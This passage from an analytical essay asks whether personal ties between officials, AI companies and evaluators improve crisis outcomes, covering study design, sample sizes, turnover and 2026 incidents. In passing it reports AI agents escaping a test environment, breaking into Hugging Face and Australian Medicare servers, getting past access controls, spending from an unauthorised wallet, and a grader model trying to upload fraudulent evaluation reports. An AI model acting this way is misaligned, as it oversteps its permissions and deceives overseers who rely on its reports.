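A second set of records covers prisoners from 303 randomly chosen companies in several camps. Among them, a prisoner with no comrades from his company had a 31% chance of dying, compared with 28% for one with five comrades and 26% for one with ten. Men with many comrades might have been healthier to begin with, so Costa and Kahn also used transfers between camps, which the Confederates often ordered because the Union army was approaching. This made the estimated benefit larger, but they warn that newly captured men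 may also have arrived in better health and with more possessions.

All the Andersonville figures compare men within one camp, so they can't show whether friendship reduced the total number of deaths. Suppose 30 of 100 men with friends die, and 50 of 100 men without friends. If everyone's risk would have been 50% without friendships, friendship saved 20 lives. But if everyone's risk would have been 40%, friendship shifted ten deaths from the men with friends to the men without, leaving the total unchanged.

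Prisoners' accounts support both possibilities. Friends nursed the sick, kept each other's spirits up and stopped each other from straying towards the line where guards would shoot, all without taking anything from other prisoners. But a gang known as the Raiders robbed weaker men of their food. Costa and Kahn doubt that gangs explain their results, because deaths did not fall after fellow prisoners hanged six Raiders in July 1864. Each extra comrade also seemed to help less than the one before, whereas a gang that competes for food should gain more from each new member.

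Neither argument rules out less obvious competition, such as two friends holding a better sleeping place against a man on his own. Still, it would be surprising if months of nursing and company had saved nobody, so friendship probably reduced total deaths by some unknown amount. In *The Saving Reach of Social Connections*, Pinker reports a newer study that found ties helped prisoners survive Nazi concentration camps, where the same question arises.

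Crowding affected prisoners' survival more than friendship did. In Costa and Kahn's model, doubling a camp from 7,500 to 15,000 men raised the risk of death from 17% to 21%. To offset that increase, a prisoner would have needed about 15 more comrades, when the median prisoner had two.

### Telling a favour from good information

None of the four main studies measured the total harm from its crisis.

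| Study | Who had the tie | Who gained | Who may have paid | Did total harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Financial executives and Geithner | Shareholders of the executives' firms | Taxpayers or competing firms | Not measured |
| Karolyi | Company executives and lenders | Borrowing companies and their employees | Banks' shareholders or companies without ties | Fewer layoffs at connected companies, total unknown |
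| Duchin and Sosyura | Banks and government, mostly through institutions | Banks that won approval | Taxpayers, through lower returns | Not measured |
| Costa and Kahn | Prisoners and their comrades | Prisoners with comrades | Prisoners without comrades | Probably, by an unknown amount |

Defenders of personal ties can fairly reply that private gain is often a by-product of public benefit. For example, an official who trusts a banker learns sooner which bank is about to fail, and the banker's shareholders benefit because the official acts in time. The experiment in India shows that a relationship can make both sides better off.

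The same ambiguity would arise in an AI crisis. Suppose that after an accident, a government orders several companies to shut down their most capable models, and the head of one persuades a minister she knows to exempt her company. The company gains whether she truthfully explained that its model lacks the fault or got a favour that puts the public at risk.

Comparing weak banks with and without connections is one way to tell whether ties carry information or bring favours. An official who knows a bank well should also know when it is beyond saving. If ties carry information, connected weak banks should therefore be less likely to get money than equally weak banks without connections, whereas favours would make them more likely to get it. Testing this would require the regulators' confidential ratings of each bank, which Duchin and Sosyura had to approximate from published accounts.

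Researchers could also follow the 87 applicants in their data that the government turned down. If unconnected banks that narrowly missed approval recovered better than connected banks that narrowly won it, connections probably led officials to the wrong choices. To measure the bailout's effect on the public, they should compare lending and job losses as well as profits.

To find out whether total harm fell, researchers have to count everyone who depended on the same limited supply. For Andersonville, that would mean comparing whole camps with similar food and crowding, where transfers had left prisoners with more comrades in some camps than in others. For floods, a dispatcher's log may show that his friend's county got seven helicopters and another got three, but researchers would also have to record where each helicopter would otherwise have gone and count deaths in both counties.

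## Collecting evidence on AI crises before the outcomes are known

Dispatchers keep logs for their own use during an emergency, and these logs seldom show who was friends with whom. Researchers can still choose what to record about future AI crises. They can record relationships before anyone knows the outcome and tries to explain it.

### A dated register of ties

A register should start from posts so that it also includes pairs of strangers. Researchers would list the posts likely to matter in an AI crisis, such as the head of security at each large AI company, the duty officer at each national cyber agency, and the lead tester at each evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities). Thirty posts make 435 possible pairs, or fewer if researchers skip pairs inside one organisation. Researchers would check who holds each post every three months.

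Researchers should question the two people in each pair separately, in case one remembers a meeting the other has forgotten. They should ask how many days the two have worked together in the past two years, when they last spoke, and whether they have ever handled a real problem together, because "Do you know her?" is too vague. Liking and trust need their own questions, since they may affect a crisis differently from shared practice. Researchers should also note any formal channel between the two offices, to compare pairs that have the same channel but different ties.

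Each person would then predict what the tie will do. An evaluator might give a 90% chance that a security chief she knows will answer an urgent message within an hour, and 50% for a security chief she has never met. Suppose many people make similar predictions, and over the following years acquaintances answer in time in 70% of cases and strangers in 65%. Ties would then have been associated with a gain of 5 percentage points, when their holders had expected 40. Researchers can also score each forecast with the Brier score,

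(forecast − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gave 90% to an answer that never came scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If a witness later says she always knew the friendship would be decisive, researchers can look up what she expected.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which could help collect some of this evidence. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file time-stamped plans for possible crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. Mengesha fears that without such plans, they will hold critical conversations for the first time in the middle of a crisis. The plans concern institutions, but each could also name the person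 the organisation would call, and researchers could ask whether the caller and that person had met. Mengesha would also reward good plans, for instance with access to public computing resources. These rewards should not depend on having personal ties, because people would then exaggerate their ties.

### Privacy, and ties that change because someone asked

A company could use a list of who knows whom in AI to find out which of its staff talk to regulators, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whose voice to imitate on the phone. A government agency may be a poor place to keep the list because its records can be made public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an AI incident after a senator asked for them.

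A university could instead store the answers under code numbers, keep the names separately and publish only totals. To prove later that nobody had edited the register, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each version on the day it was finished. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one answer would almost certainly change it. People could refuse to answer, and those with confidential back-channels probably would. The register might therefore miss a tie like the one between Scali and Feklisov, so it would have to record a refusal as "unknown".

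Asking about ties may also create them. An official who notices while filling in the form that she knows nobody at a major AI company may go and introduce herself. This might improve safety, but it would leave the researchers with one fewer pair of strangers to compare with pairs who know each other. Someone who has predicted that a friend will answer might also call that friend first to make the prediction come true.

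Researchers can measure the first of these effects by randomly choosing half the posts to fill in the form, then using calendars to count the new acquaintances in each half a year later. If the half that filled in the form made more, the form probably caused the difference.

### Which incidents go on the list

Mengesha points out that harms from AI often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. A rule such as "every serious AI crisis" would therefore let researchers pick the cases they liked. The rule should instead select cases by how they begin. It could cover every case in which an AI system enters or changes another organisation's computers without permission and people from at least two organisations have to respond. Researchers would list each case the day they hear of it, whether it later becomes a disaster or is easily resolved. They could not add the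 crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they already know that he returned.

Companies can't be the only source of cases. In *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, MacDonald (2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Researchers should also collect cases from journalists, governments and victims, and note where each one came from.

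The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many cases are missing from both. Suppose a company lists 19 incidents, journalists find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The company has listed half of the incidents the journalists found. If it has also listed half of all incidents, there were 19 × 10/5 = 38, of which 14 are on neither list. This assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. But journalists often learn of an incident from the company itself, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

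### Rating outcomes without knowing about the ties

As with floods, the coders who rate the outcomes should not know who had a tie. Researchers would choose the measures in advance, such as how many people's data leaked, how long services were down and what the incident had cost after 30 days. They would record the speed of the warning separately, because a fast warning sometimes does not prevent any harm.

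Before the coder rates the files, someone else would remove names, greetings and mentions of friendship, since a greeting like "Hi Sam" or "Dear Sir or Madam" indicates whether the two people knew each other. After each rating, the coder would guess whether they did. If coders guess right much more often than chance, the files still contain clues.

Two coders should rate each incident. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each coder calls half the endings good, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

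Coders also need original documents, because news reports can get basic facts wrong. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July. Information Age, using documents released in parliament, gives it as 19 June, Australian time, and an error of a month would make any measure of delay unreliable.

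### Why real crises will not be enough

Suppose 50% of crises end well without a tie and 65% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of crises needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The next bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 crises in each group, or 340 in total. At five AI crises a year, collecting them would take 68 years. If only one crisis in five involved a tie, researchers would need more than 500 crises.

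Related incidents carry less information than their number suggests. If *m* incidents all involve the same tie, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, they are worth about

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent incidents. With ρ at 0.3, 19 incidents that all pass between the same two friends are worth about three.

Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, are much more common than crises. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) covers notices that OpenAI had sent by 26 September about misbehaving agents. A researcher could compare recipients who knew someone at OpenAI with recipients who didn't, and count how many in each group acted within a day. With 50 in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference between 50% and about 77%, but would usually miss one between 50% and 65%.

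Recording response times in hours would keep information that a yes-or-no measure discards. If those times follow a bell curve, perhaps after a standard adjustment for a few very slow replies, detecting an effect as large as a rise from 50% to 65% takes about 106 cases per group instead of 170.

Near misses may still be a poor guide to the worst crises. Knowing someone might speed up the reply to a routine warning but make no difference when two governments are accusing each other of sabotage. It might also matter more then, because officials have more reason to doubt what strangers tell them. Small incidents can show whether friends answer sooner, share more or check less, but researchers have to simulate the large crises.

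### Exercises in which chance picks the partners

In an exercise, researchers can give every pair the same crisis and randomly choose which pairs have met beforehand. They would start with people the register shows to be strangers, such as a government official and a security engineer from an AI company. Everyone would spend a day on the same training, half with their partner for the later crisis and half with somebody else.

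Both halves have to train because a drill gives people a better plan as well as new acquaintances, as Boston's marathon planning did. Another group could train with somebody else and only have dinner with their future partner, which would be a longer version of the phone call in the rapport experiments.

The simulated crisis should take place months after the introductions, since goodwill may fade. If one partner has changed jobs by then, the successor should take part, and the researchers should still count the pair in its original group. The result would then include the effect of losing ties to turnover, which anyone deciding whether to fund introductions needs to know.

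In some of the scenarios, trust should lead to a worse outcome. For example, the engineer might honestly but wrongly tell the official that a stolen model cannot run outside the company's data centre, and an official who trusts her might skip the check. If quick agreement always wins, ties will look useful because the organisers designed the game that way. The score should also include harm to others outside the pair, such as another company waiting for the same government response team.

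Two groups of 170 pairs would need 680 people, and three would need 1,020. That many busy officials will not volunteer. But if each pair faced four different scenarios, and any two results from the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, about 81 pairs per group would be enough. Two groups would then need 324 people, which organisers could reach by pooling eight exercises with about 20 pairs each. All eight would have to use the same scenarios and scoring.

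Mengesha already wants drills to feed into his registry. Anyone who runs one could easily assign partners at random and ask beforehand who has met whom. The main weakness is that people in an exercise risk nothing. In a real crisis, an engineer might want to warn her friend in government, but a company lawyer might tell her to wait. Unless someone plays the lawyer, the exercise will exaggerate what the friendship can do.

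### Trying the method on the events of 2026

The incidents below made news for reasons other than personal ties, so they are a fairer sample than a collection of famous friendships. Nobody is known to have registered the ties beforehand, so the incidents can show what a researcher would need to find out, but not whether ties helped.

**OpenAI's published incidents.** In September OpenAI published six incidents, which *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. By mid-October the list had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital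 beds. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

OpenAI did not name the hospital website, so outsiders can't ask whether anyone there knew anyone at OpenAI. The wallet's owner may be impossible to identify. Other cases would fail the inclusion rule. On 6 October, for example, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. If only OpenAI had to respond, its staff could not have had ties to a second organisation involved in the case. A researcher would have to check all 19 cases this way before counting any of them, and would need OpenAI's records of whom it contacted.

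**The Medicare breach.** This case has the best public timeline of the three, thanks to the documents that Information Age summarises.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unnoticed in an inbox |
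| 11 to about 19 September | about 8 days | Staff checked the report, and word reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator |

Nobody at OpenAI could have called a friend about the breach before the company noticed it. Someone could have called at any time after that, but whether anybody tried is not public. OpenAI's security team wrote to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The choice of address doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew someone in Canberra, because a person with a friend in the Australian government may have followed the usual procedure anyway. A researcher would have to ask the senders and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, whom they knew on 12 August.

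The phone call between Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Sam Altman does not settle this either. ABC News reports that it took place just before Albanese made the breach public, about two weeks after the email, and heads of government can call company bosses they have never met.

The outcome also has to be judged carefully. Albanese called the delay unacceptable, but the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Earlier notice would have closed a security hole sooner and spared OpenAI some embarrassment. Whether it would have prevented harm to patients depends on whether somebody else found the same hole that summer.

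The next case may be easier to study. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company would now notify those affected immediately. If OpenAI's next warning to Australia arrives within hours, the reason could be the new rule, the people its staff met during the inquiry, or both. Researchers could compare Australia with countries where the same rule applies but OpenAI's staff know nobody, provided they record who knows whom before the warning.

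**The cryptography findings.** Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". Three days earlier, American cyber officials had confirmed that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Others knew too, including the head of the internet company Cloudflare, whom Ma (2026) quotes in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* as saying "we were briefed on something".

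The companies did not say who made the first contact, whether it went through a standing channel or a private number, or how each company learned of the other's findings. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so interviews may not reveal them soon.

The same events could support opposite stories about personal ties. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the government coordinating to calm the public, which someone who believes ties matter might credit to people who knew each other. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the disclosure process as messy and confusing, which the same person might blame on a lack of ties. Neither inference is sound while outsiders don't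 know which of the people involved had already met.

Comparing this case with the Medicare breach would not help much. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot calculate how many days "promptly" meant and compare that with OpenAI's 29 or more in the Medicare breach. Even with the dates, the situations were very different, because OpenAI had to tell a foreign government that OpenAI's own agent had broken in, while the companies in the cryptography case were American and were telling their own government about flaws in mathematics that they had not caused.

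One advantage of the cryptography case is that nobody yet knows how it will end. Both companies have said they will move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027. A trusted outsider with the necessary clearance could now ask the people involved whom they called, whom they already knew and what they expect those relationships to change, then seal the answers. In July 2027, researchers who had not seen the answers could check whether the companies met the deadline and whether anyone had used the weaknesses in an attack.

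## How much relationship-building the evidence justifies

Someone who has to allocate time or money this year can't wait until July 2027, let alone for several hundred AI crises. The head of a small group that evaluates AI models, for example, could spend a few days a month getting to know security staff at AI companies and government officials. She can't learn from any study how much those ties would help, but she can work out what that depends on and which of those factors she can influence.

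### Four numbers to multiply

The expected gain from one tie is the product of four numbers:

gain = chance of a crisis that involves this pair × chance that both are still in post × chance that the tie can affect the decision × change in the chance of a good outcome when it can.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that she and a particular security chief will face the same crisis two years from now, and that each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. Each has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of still being in post after two years, so the chance that both are is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. If their tie can always affect the decision and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, the gain is 0.10 × 0.41 × 5, or about 0.2 percentage points. On average, it would take about 490 such ties to turn one bad outcome into a good one.

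The tie often can't affect the decision, because neither person makes it or a lawyer tells them not to talk. The table shows the gain in percentage points under different assumptions.

| Effect when the tie can act | It always can | It can half the time | It can one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 points | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 15 points | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

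These numbers are invented. The studies of doctors, embassies and monarchs found effects from about half a point to 5 points or more, but those effects were for other kinds of ties and outcomes, so she can't use them to decide which row is right.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the gain, so the numbers she knows least about matter most. She can probably estimate turnover to within a factor of two, but her guesses about the chance of a crisis and the chance that her contact can act could each be wrong by a factor of ten. Only the effect can be zero or negative, so it determines whether she should build ties at all.

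She has most control over the chance that a crisis will involve a given tie, because she chooses whom to meet. The 30 posts in the register described earlier make 435 pairs. If the next two years bring one crisis that involves three of those pairs, a random pair has a 0.7% chance of being among them, and the gain falls from 0.2 points to about 0.014. Ten ties between well-chosen posts could therefore do more good than a hundred made by talking to whoever is at conferences. But she can't add up the gains from each tie, because once she knows two people in a company's security team, a third acquaintance there will add little.

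If she gives a 40% chance to no effect, 40% to 5 points and 20% to 15 points, the average is 5 points and the expected gain is still 0.2, so uncertainty about the effect alone isn't a reason to wait. It is a reason to find out more before she spends a lot, because there is a 40% chance that all the spending would be wasted.

### How long contacts stay

A yearly turnover of 20% is realistic for some AI companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of millions of people, measured how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with their company two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results for four companies, shown in the first column below. The other columns are calculated from it.

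| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover | Both still there, if the other person's turnover is 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 51% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 43% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 41% |

Choosing a contact at Anthropic over one at Meta would raise the expected gain by 25%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the effect.

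The figures are also a few years old, and DeepMind may have changed since. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left, according to data from the firm Zeki reported in Fortune (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. The fall could mean that more people are leaving or that DeepMind is hiring fewer, so the ratio doesn't measure turnover. Two companies of 1,000 people would have the same ratio if one hired 400 and lost 200 while the other hired 100 and lost 50, but a particular contact would be four times as likely to leave the first.

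SignalFire's figures probably overstate how long a contact stays useful, because someone can leave a post without leaving the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI's head of preparedness, who had worked on catastrophic risks, became an intern on a healthcare team. He would still count as retained. Posts can also disappear, as happened when OpenAI later broke up the preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts it as the third safety unit the company has dismantled.

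Safety staff may also leave more often than their colleagues. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported that several safety researchers at leading AI companies had publicly quit within a week that February. But this evidence is again selected on the outcome, because journalists rarely write about safety researchers who stay.

SignalFire counted only company employees. American ambassadors, who usually serve about three years, are a rough guide for officials. Someone who meets an ambassador at a random point in a three-year term has a one in three chance of finding her there two years later. If the odds are the same for an AI official, there is a 22% chance that both the official and a contact at OpenAI will still be in place after two years. The evaluator could improve those odds by meeting officials soon after they arrive.

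The time between forming a tie and needing it matters more than the choice of company. If each person has a 20% chance of leaving their post each year, the chance that both remain halves about every 19 months, falling to 26% after three years and 11% after five. Most ties formed now for a crisis in 2031 will have lapsed by then unless somebody renews them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even people still in their jobs may not be free to use their ties. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's technical contact was Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher. METR published a detailed report in late August, and about a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety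 researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but OpenAI gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak, who wrote that "Talking to METR was my job," says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR.

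Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making its policies "in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He says he discussed this with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Korbak's and Balesni's accounts concern ties outside the company, but Wang's does not. She says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

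Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule about how to do it. Either way, OpenAI decided what its employees could tell people at other organisations, and it could end their part in the work in a day. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

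Two of the numbers in the estimate, the chance that both people are still in their jobs and the chance that their tie can affect the decision, may be lower in a crisis than in ordinary times. A company has the most to hide or protect during a crisis, and the people closest to an incident handle its most sensitive information. A contact who normally talks freely with the evaluator may be unable to do so during an investigation.

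A company has good reasons to set such limits. If an employee tells a trusted friend about a security hole, anyone who reads the friend's email may learn about it too, and outsiders who depend on private favours can't show anyone else how they got their information. But a company could also use the same limits to avoid embarrassment. On 9 September, three weeks before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company might have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

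OpenAI and METR kept working together after Korbak was no longer involved. In November OpenAI named METR as one of four groups whose staff would assess its systems from inside the company. Nobody has published a comparison of how well the work goes with and without Korbak, so he may still have been valuable. In their letter, the three call close communication with people outside OpenAI "essential to building trust". As with Richardson and Kidd, the test is whether Korbak told METR anything that a stranger would have held back.

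Leaving a job doesn't always end a tie, as the researchers' earlier careers illustrate. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI institute. When they moved, their former colleagues gained an acquaintance inside OpenAI. The estimate leaves this out, so it somewhat overstates the loss of ties from turnover.

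### Why invest on weak evidence

Some ties take almost no time to build. If the evaluator already has a video meeting with a company, she and the security chief could stay on for half an hour afterwards, which takes one person-hour in total. If that produces a tie with a tenth of the effect in the example, or half a percentage point, the gain is about 0.02 points per hour. A closer tie that adds 5 points but takes each of them four working days gains only about 0.003 points per hour. The negotiation experiments suggest that a few minutes of conversation can help, at least if the negotiation follows soon afterwards. She should therefore make brief introductions before she tries to build a few deep friendships.

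Another argument is that people can't form ties in a hurry. That is true of shared practice, but people can come to like each other fairly quickly. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that rules are also slow to make. If the letter is accurate, Korbak and METR found each other easily, but OpenAI was still working out what he could say.

The most common argument for building relationships is that the stakes are high. If a crisis threatened 10,000 lives, and a good outcome would save them all, raising the chance of that outcome by 0.2 percentage points would save about 20 lives on average, which would easily justify eight days of work. This argument strongly supports preparing for AI crises but only weakly supports doing so by building relationships, because high stakes raise the value of a tested emergency plan just as much. If she accepted every project with a tiny chance of preventing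 a catastrophe, she would have far more projects than she had days to work on them.

### What the time and the access cost

The evaluator isn't testing models on the days she spends with officials, and finding one dangerous flaw might do more good than any number of introductions. She also has to maintain her ties. Seeing each of 40 contacts for half a day twice a year would take 40 days, nearly a fifth of her working year.

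Closeness may also affect her judgment. An evaluator who depends on a company for access, and likes the people there, has two reasons to describe its failings gently. Suppose crises of this kind end badly half the time. The tie in the example lowers the chance of a bad ending by 0.2 percentage points. If friendlier reviews let more problems through and raised the chance of a crisis from 10% to 10.5%, they would add 0.25 points, more than cancelling the gain. But if the security chief trusts her enough to mention problems early, and this lowers the chance of a crisis to 9.5%, the 0.25-point reduction is larger than the benefit of the tie during a crisis.

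It is unclear which of these is more likely, but people who arrange access to AI companies take the danger seriously. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced the programme in November, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit research group will accept no payment and will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and the two expect to arrange a larger assessment in 2027, so Transluce still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

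### What remains when people leave

The same days could also buy arrangements that depend less on particular people. Using the same 20% yearly turnover, they compare as follows.

| Option | Chance it still works after two years | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A tie between two people | 41% | Either of them leaves |
| A named contact and a deputy in each office, all acquainted | 76% | Both people in one office leave |
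| A tie that each leaver hands over to a successor | Higher than 41%, but the new tie is weaker | Someone leaves without notice |
| A written protocol | Depends on whether somebody keeps it up to date | Nobody reads the inbox, or the protocol doesn't fit the crisis |
| A joint drill | The ties fade, but improvements to the plan remain | Most of the people who practised have gone |

The chance that at least one of two people remains is 1 − 0.36² = 0.87, and squaring this, because both offices need somebody, gives 76%. Inviting the deputies takes four people's time instead of two, which the extra reliability roughly justifies. It also makes it more likely that someone in each office is awake at 3 a.m. The calculation assumes that people leave independently. If a company dissolves a whole team, as OpenAI did with preparedness, a contact and deputy in that team will leave together, so they should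 come from different teams.

Handovers take less time. If everyone who leaves spends an hour introducing a successor, and the new tie is half as effective as the old one, the expected gain in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.35 percentage points. The study of loan officers' absences suggests that handovers can work, since the harm was smaller when the bank had time to prepare. A handover would have failed at OpenAI, where Korbak lost his badge the day he learned of his dismissal.

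A written protocol can be worth as much as a personal tie even if it is less effective. If it has an 80% chance of being up to date when the crisis comes, it needs to add only about 2.6 percentage points to match a tie that adds 5, and it covers everyone in both offices. But a protocol can fail completely. OpenAI's warning to Australia went to an official address and sat unread for almost 36 hours. A call to someone at Services Australia might have got it read that evening. A drill a month earlier might have done the same by revealing that nobody was watching the inbox.

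The agreements of November 2026 show how much a protocol can settle in advance. Under Transluce's agreement, a dispute about access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to a committee of the board. If the contact resigns, Transluce still knows where to take its complaint. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

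Protocols can also prevent ties from doing any good. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo's staff may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group called Nightingale, objected that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. A nervous engineer is unlikely to raise a doubt if her employer will hear about it first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

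There is little direct evidence that protocols or drills improve the outcomes of AI crises, so comparing them with personal ties depends mostly on which of them last when staff change. The options also support each other. A protocol gives two people permission to talk, a drill tests whether the protocol works, and people who know each other are more likely to keep it up to date.

### What to do now, what to try and what to leave

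On present evidence, the evaluator should spend a little time introducing people in the few posts most likely to face the same crisis. For each important pair of offices, she should get the names of a contact and a deputy in writing, agree that anyone who leaves will introduce a successor, and call the numbers twice a year to see who answers. She should also ask both employers to state in writing what these people may tell each other during an incident and who can approve exceptions. The OpenAI letter includes much the same request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety groups. These steps would take her perhaps a few days a year, and most of them would be worthwhile even if personal ties made no difference.

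Joint drills cost more than introductions, but they are worth trying on a small scale because the evidence on doctors and crews favours shared practice. Organisers should assign partners at random, as described in the previous section, so that each drill also adds to the evidence. Placing staff inside another organisation for a few weeks is also a reasonable experiment, if both sides record in advance what they expect to learn and the visitors publish what the host refused to show them.

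She would need stronger evidence before hiring someone full-time to cultivate relationships, paying for regular retreats, or relying on a friend at a company that could be given a written duty to report incidents. Randomised exercises could supply that evidence if partners who had already met did clearly better than strangers. If they did no better, she should stop at introductions and spend the remaining days on protocols and testing. She should not soften a safety finding to protect a relationship, even if having met helps partners in the exercises. The exercises would measure how partners handle a crisis, and a softened finding could help cause one.
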